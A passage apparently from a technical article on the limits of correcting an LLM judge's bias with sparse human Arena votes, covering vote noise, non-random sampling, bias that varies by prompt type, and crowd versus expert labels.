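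Noise in the human votes limits the agreement. The earlier estimates put the highest possible accuracy on Arena votes at roughly 74% to 81%. At those rates, even an ideal judge that only names winners would make each human vote worth about 1.3 to 1.6 votes, so the method eases label sparsity only modestly.

The correction also requires the battles with human votes to be a random sample of all battles. Boyeau and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail otherwise, and offer a variant for when the two sets differ. Suppose the judge overrates A by 8 points in English and not at all in Arabic. If all the human votes are in English but half the judge's labels are in Arabic, the correction subtracts 8 points in both languages and underrates A by 4 points overall.

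Even with a random sample, the basic correction removes only the judge's average bias. A judge that overrates A on code and underrates it on poetry could have no overall bias, yet it would still mislead a router trained on its labels. Correcting the bias separately for each kind of prompt requires human votes on each kind, which sparse data lack. Meta-Router's correction by type of prompt, described earlier, also requires these votes.

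Finally, the method treats the human votes as the truth. If voters skim and favour long answers, it will adjust an impartial judge's ratings to match their bias. It keeps minority votes but averages them with the rest. Boyeau and colleagues point out that the cheap labels could instead come from the crowd and the scarce, reliable ones from experts. Arena's votes would then take the judge's place, and a random sample of battles judged by experts would show how far the crowd's average differs from the experts'.
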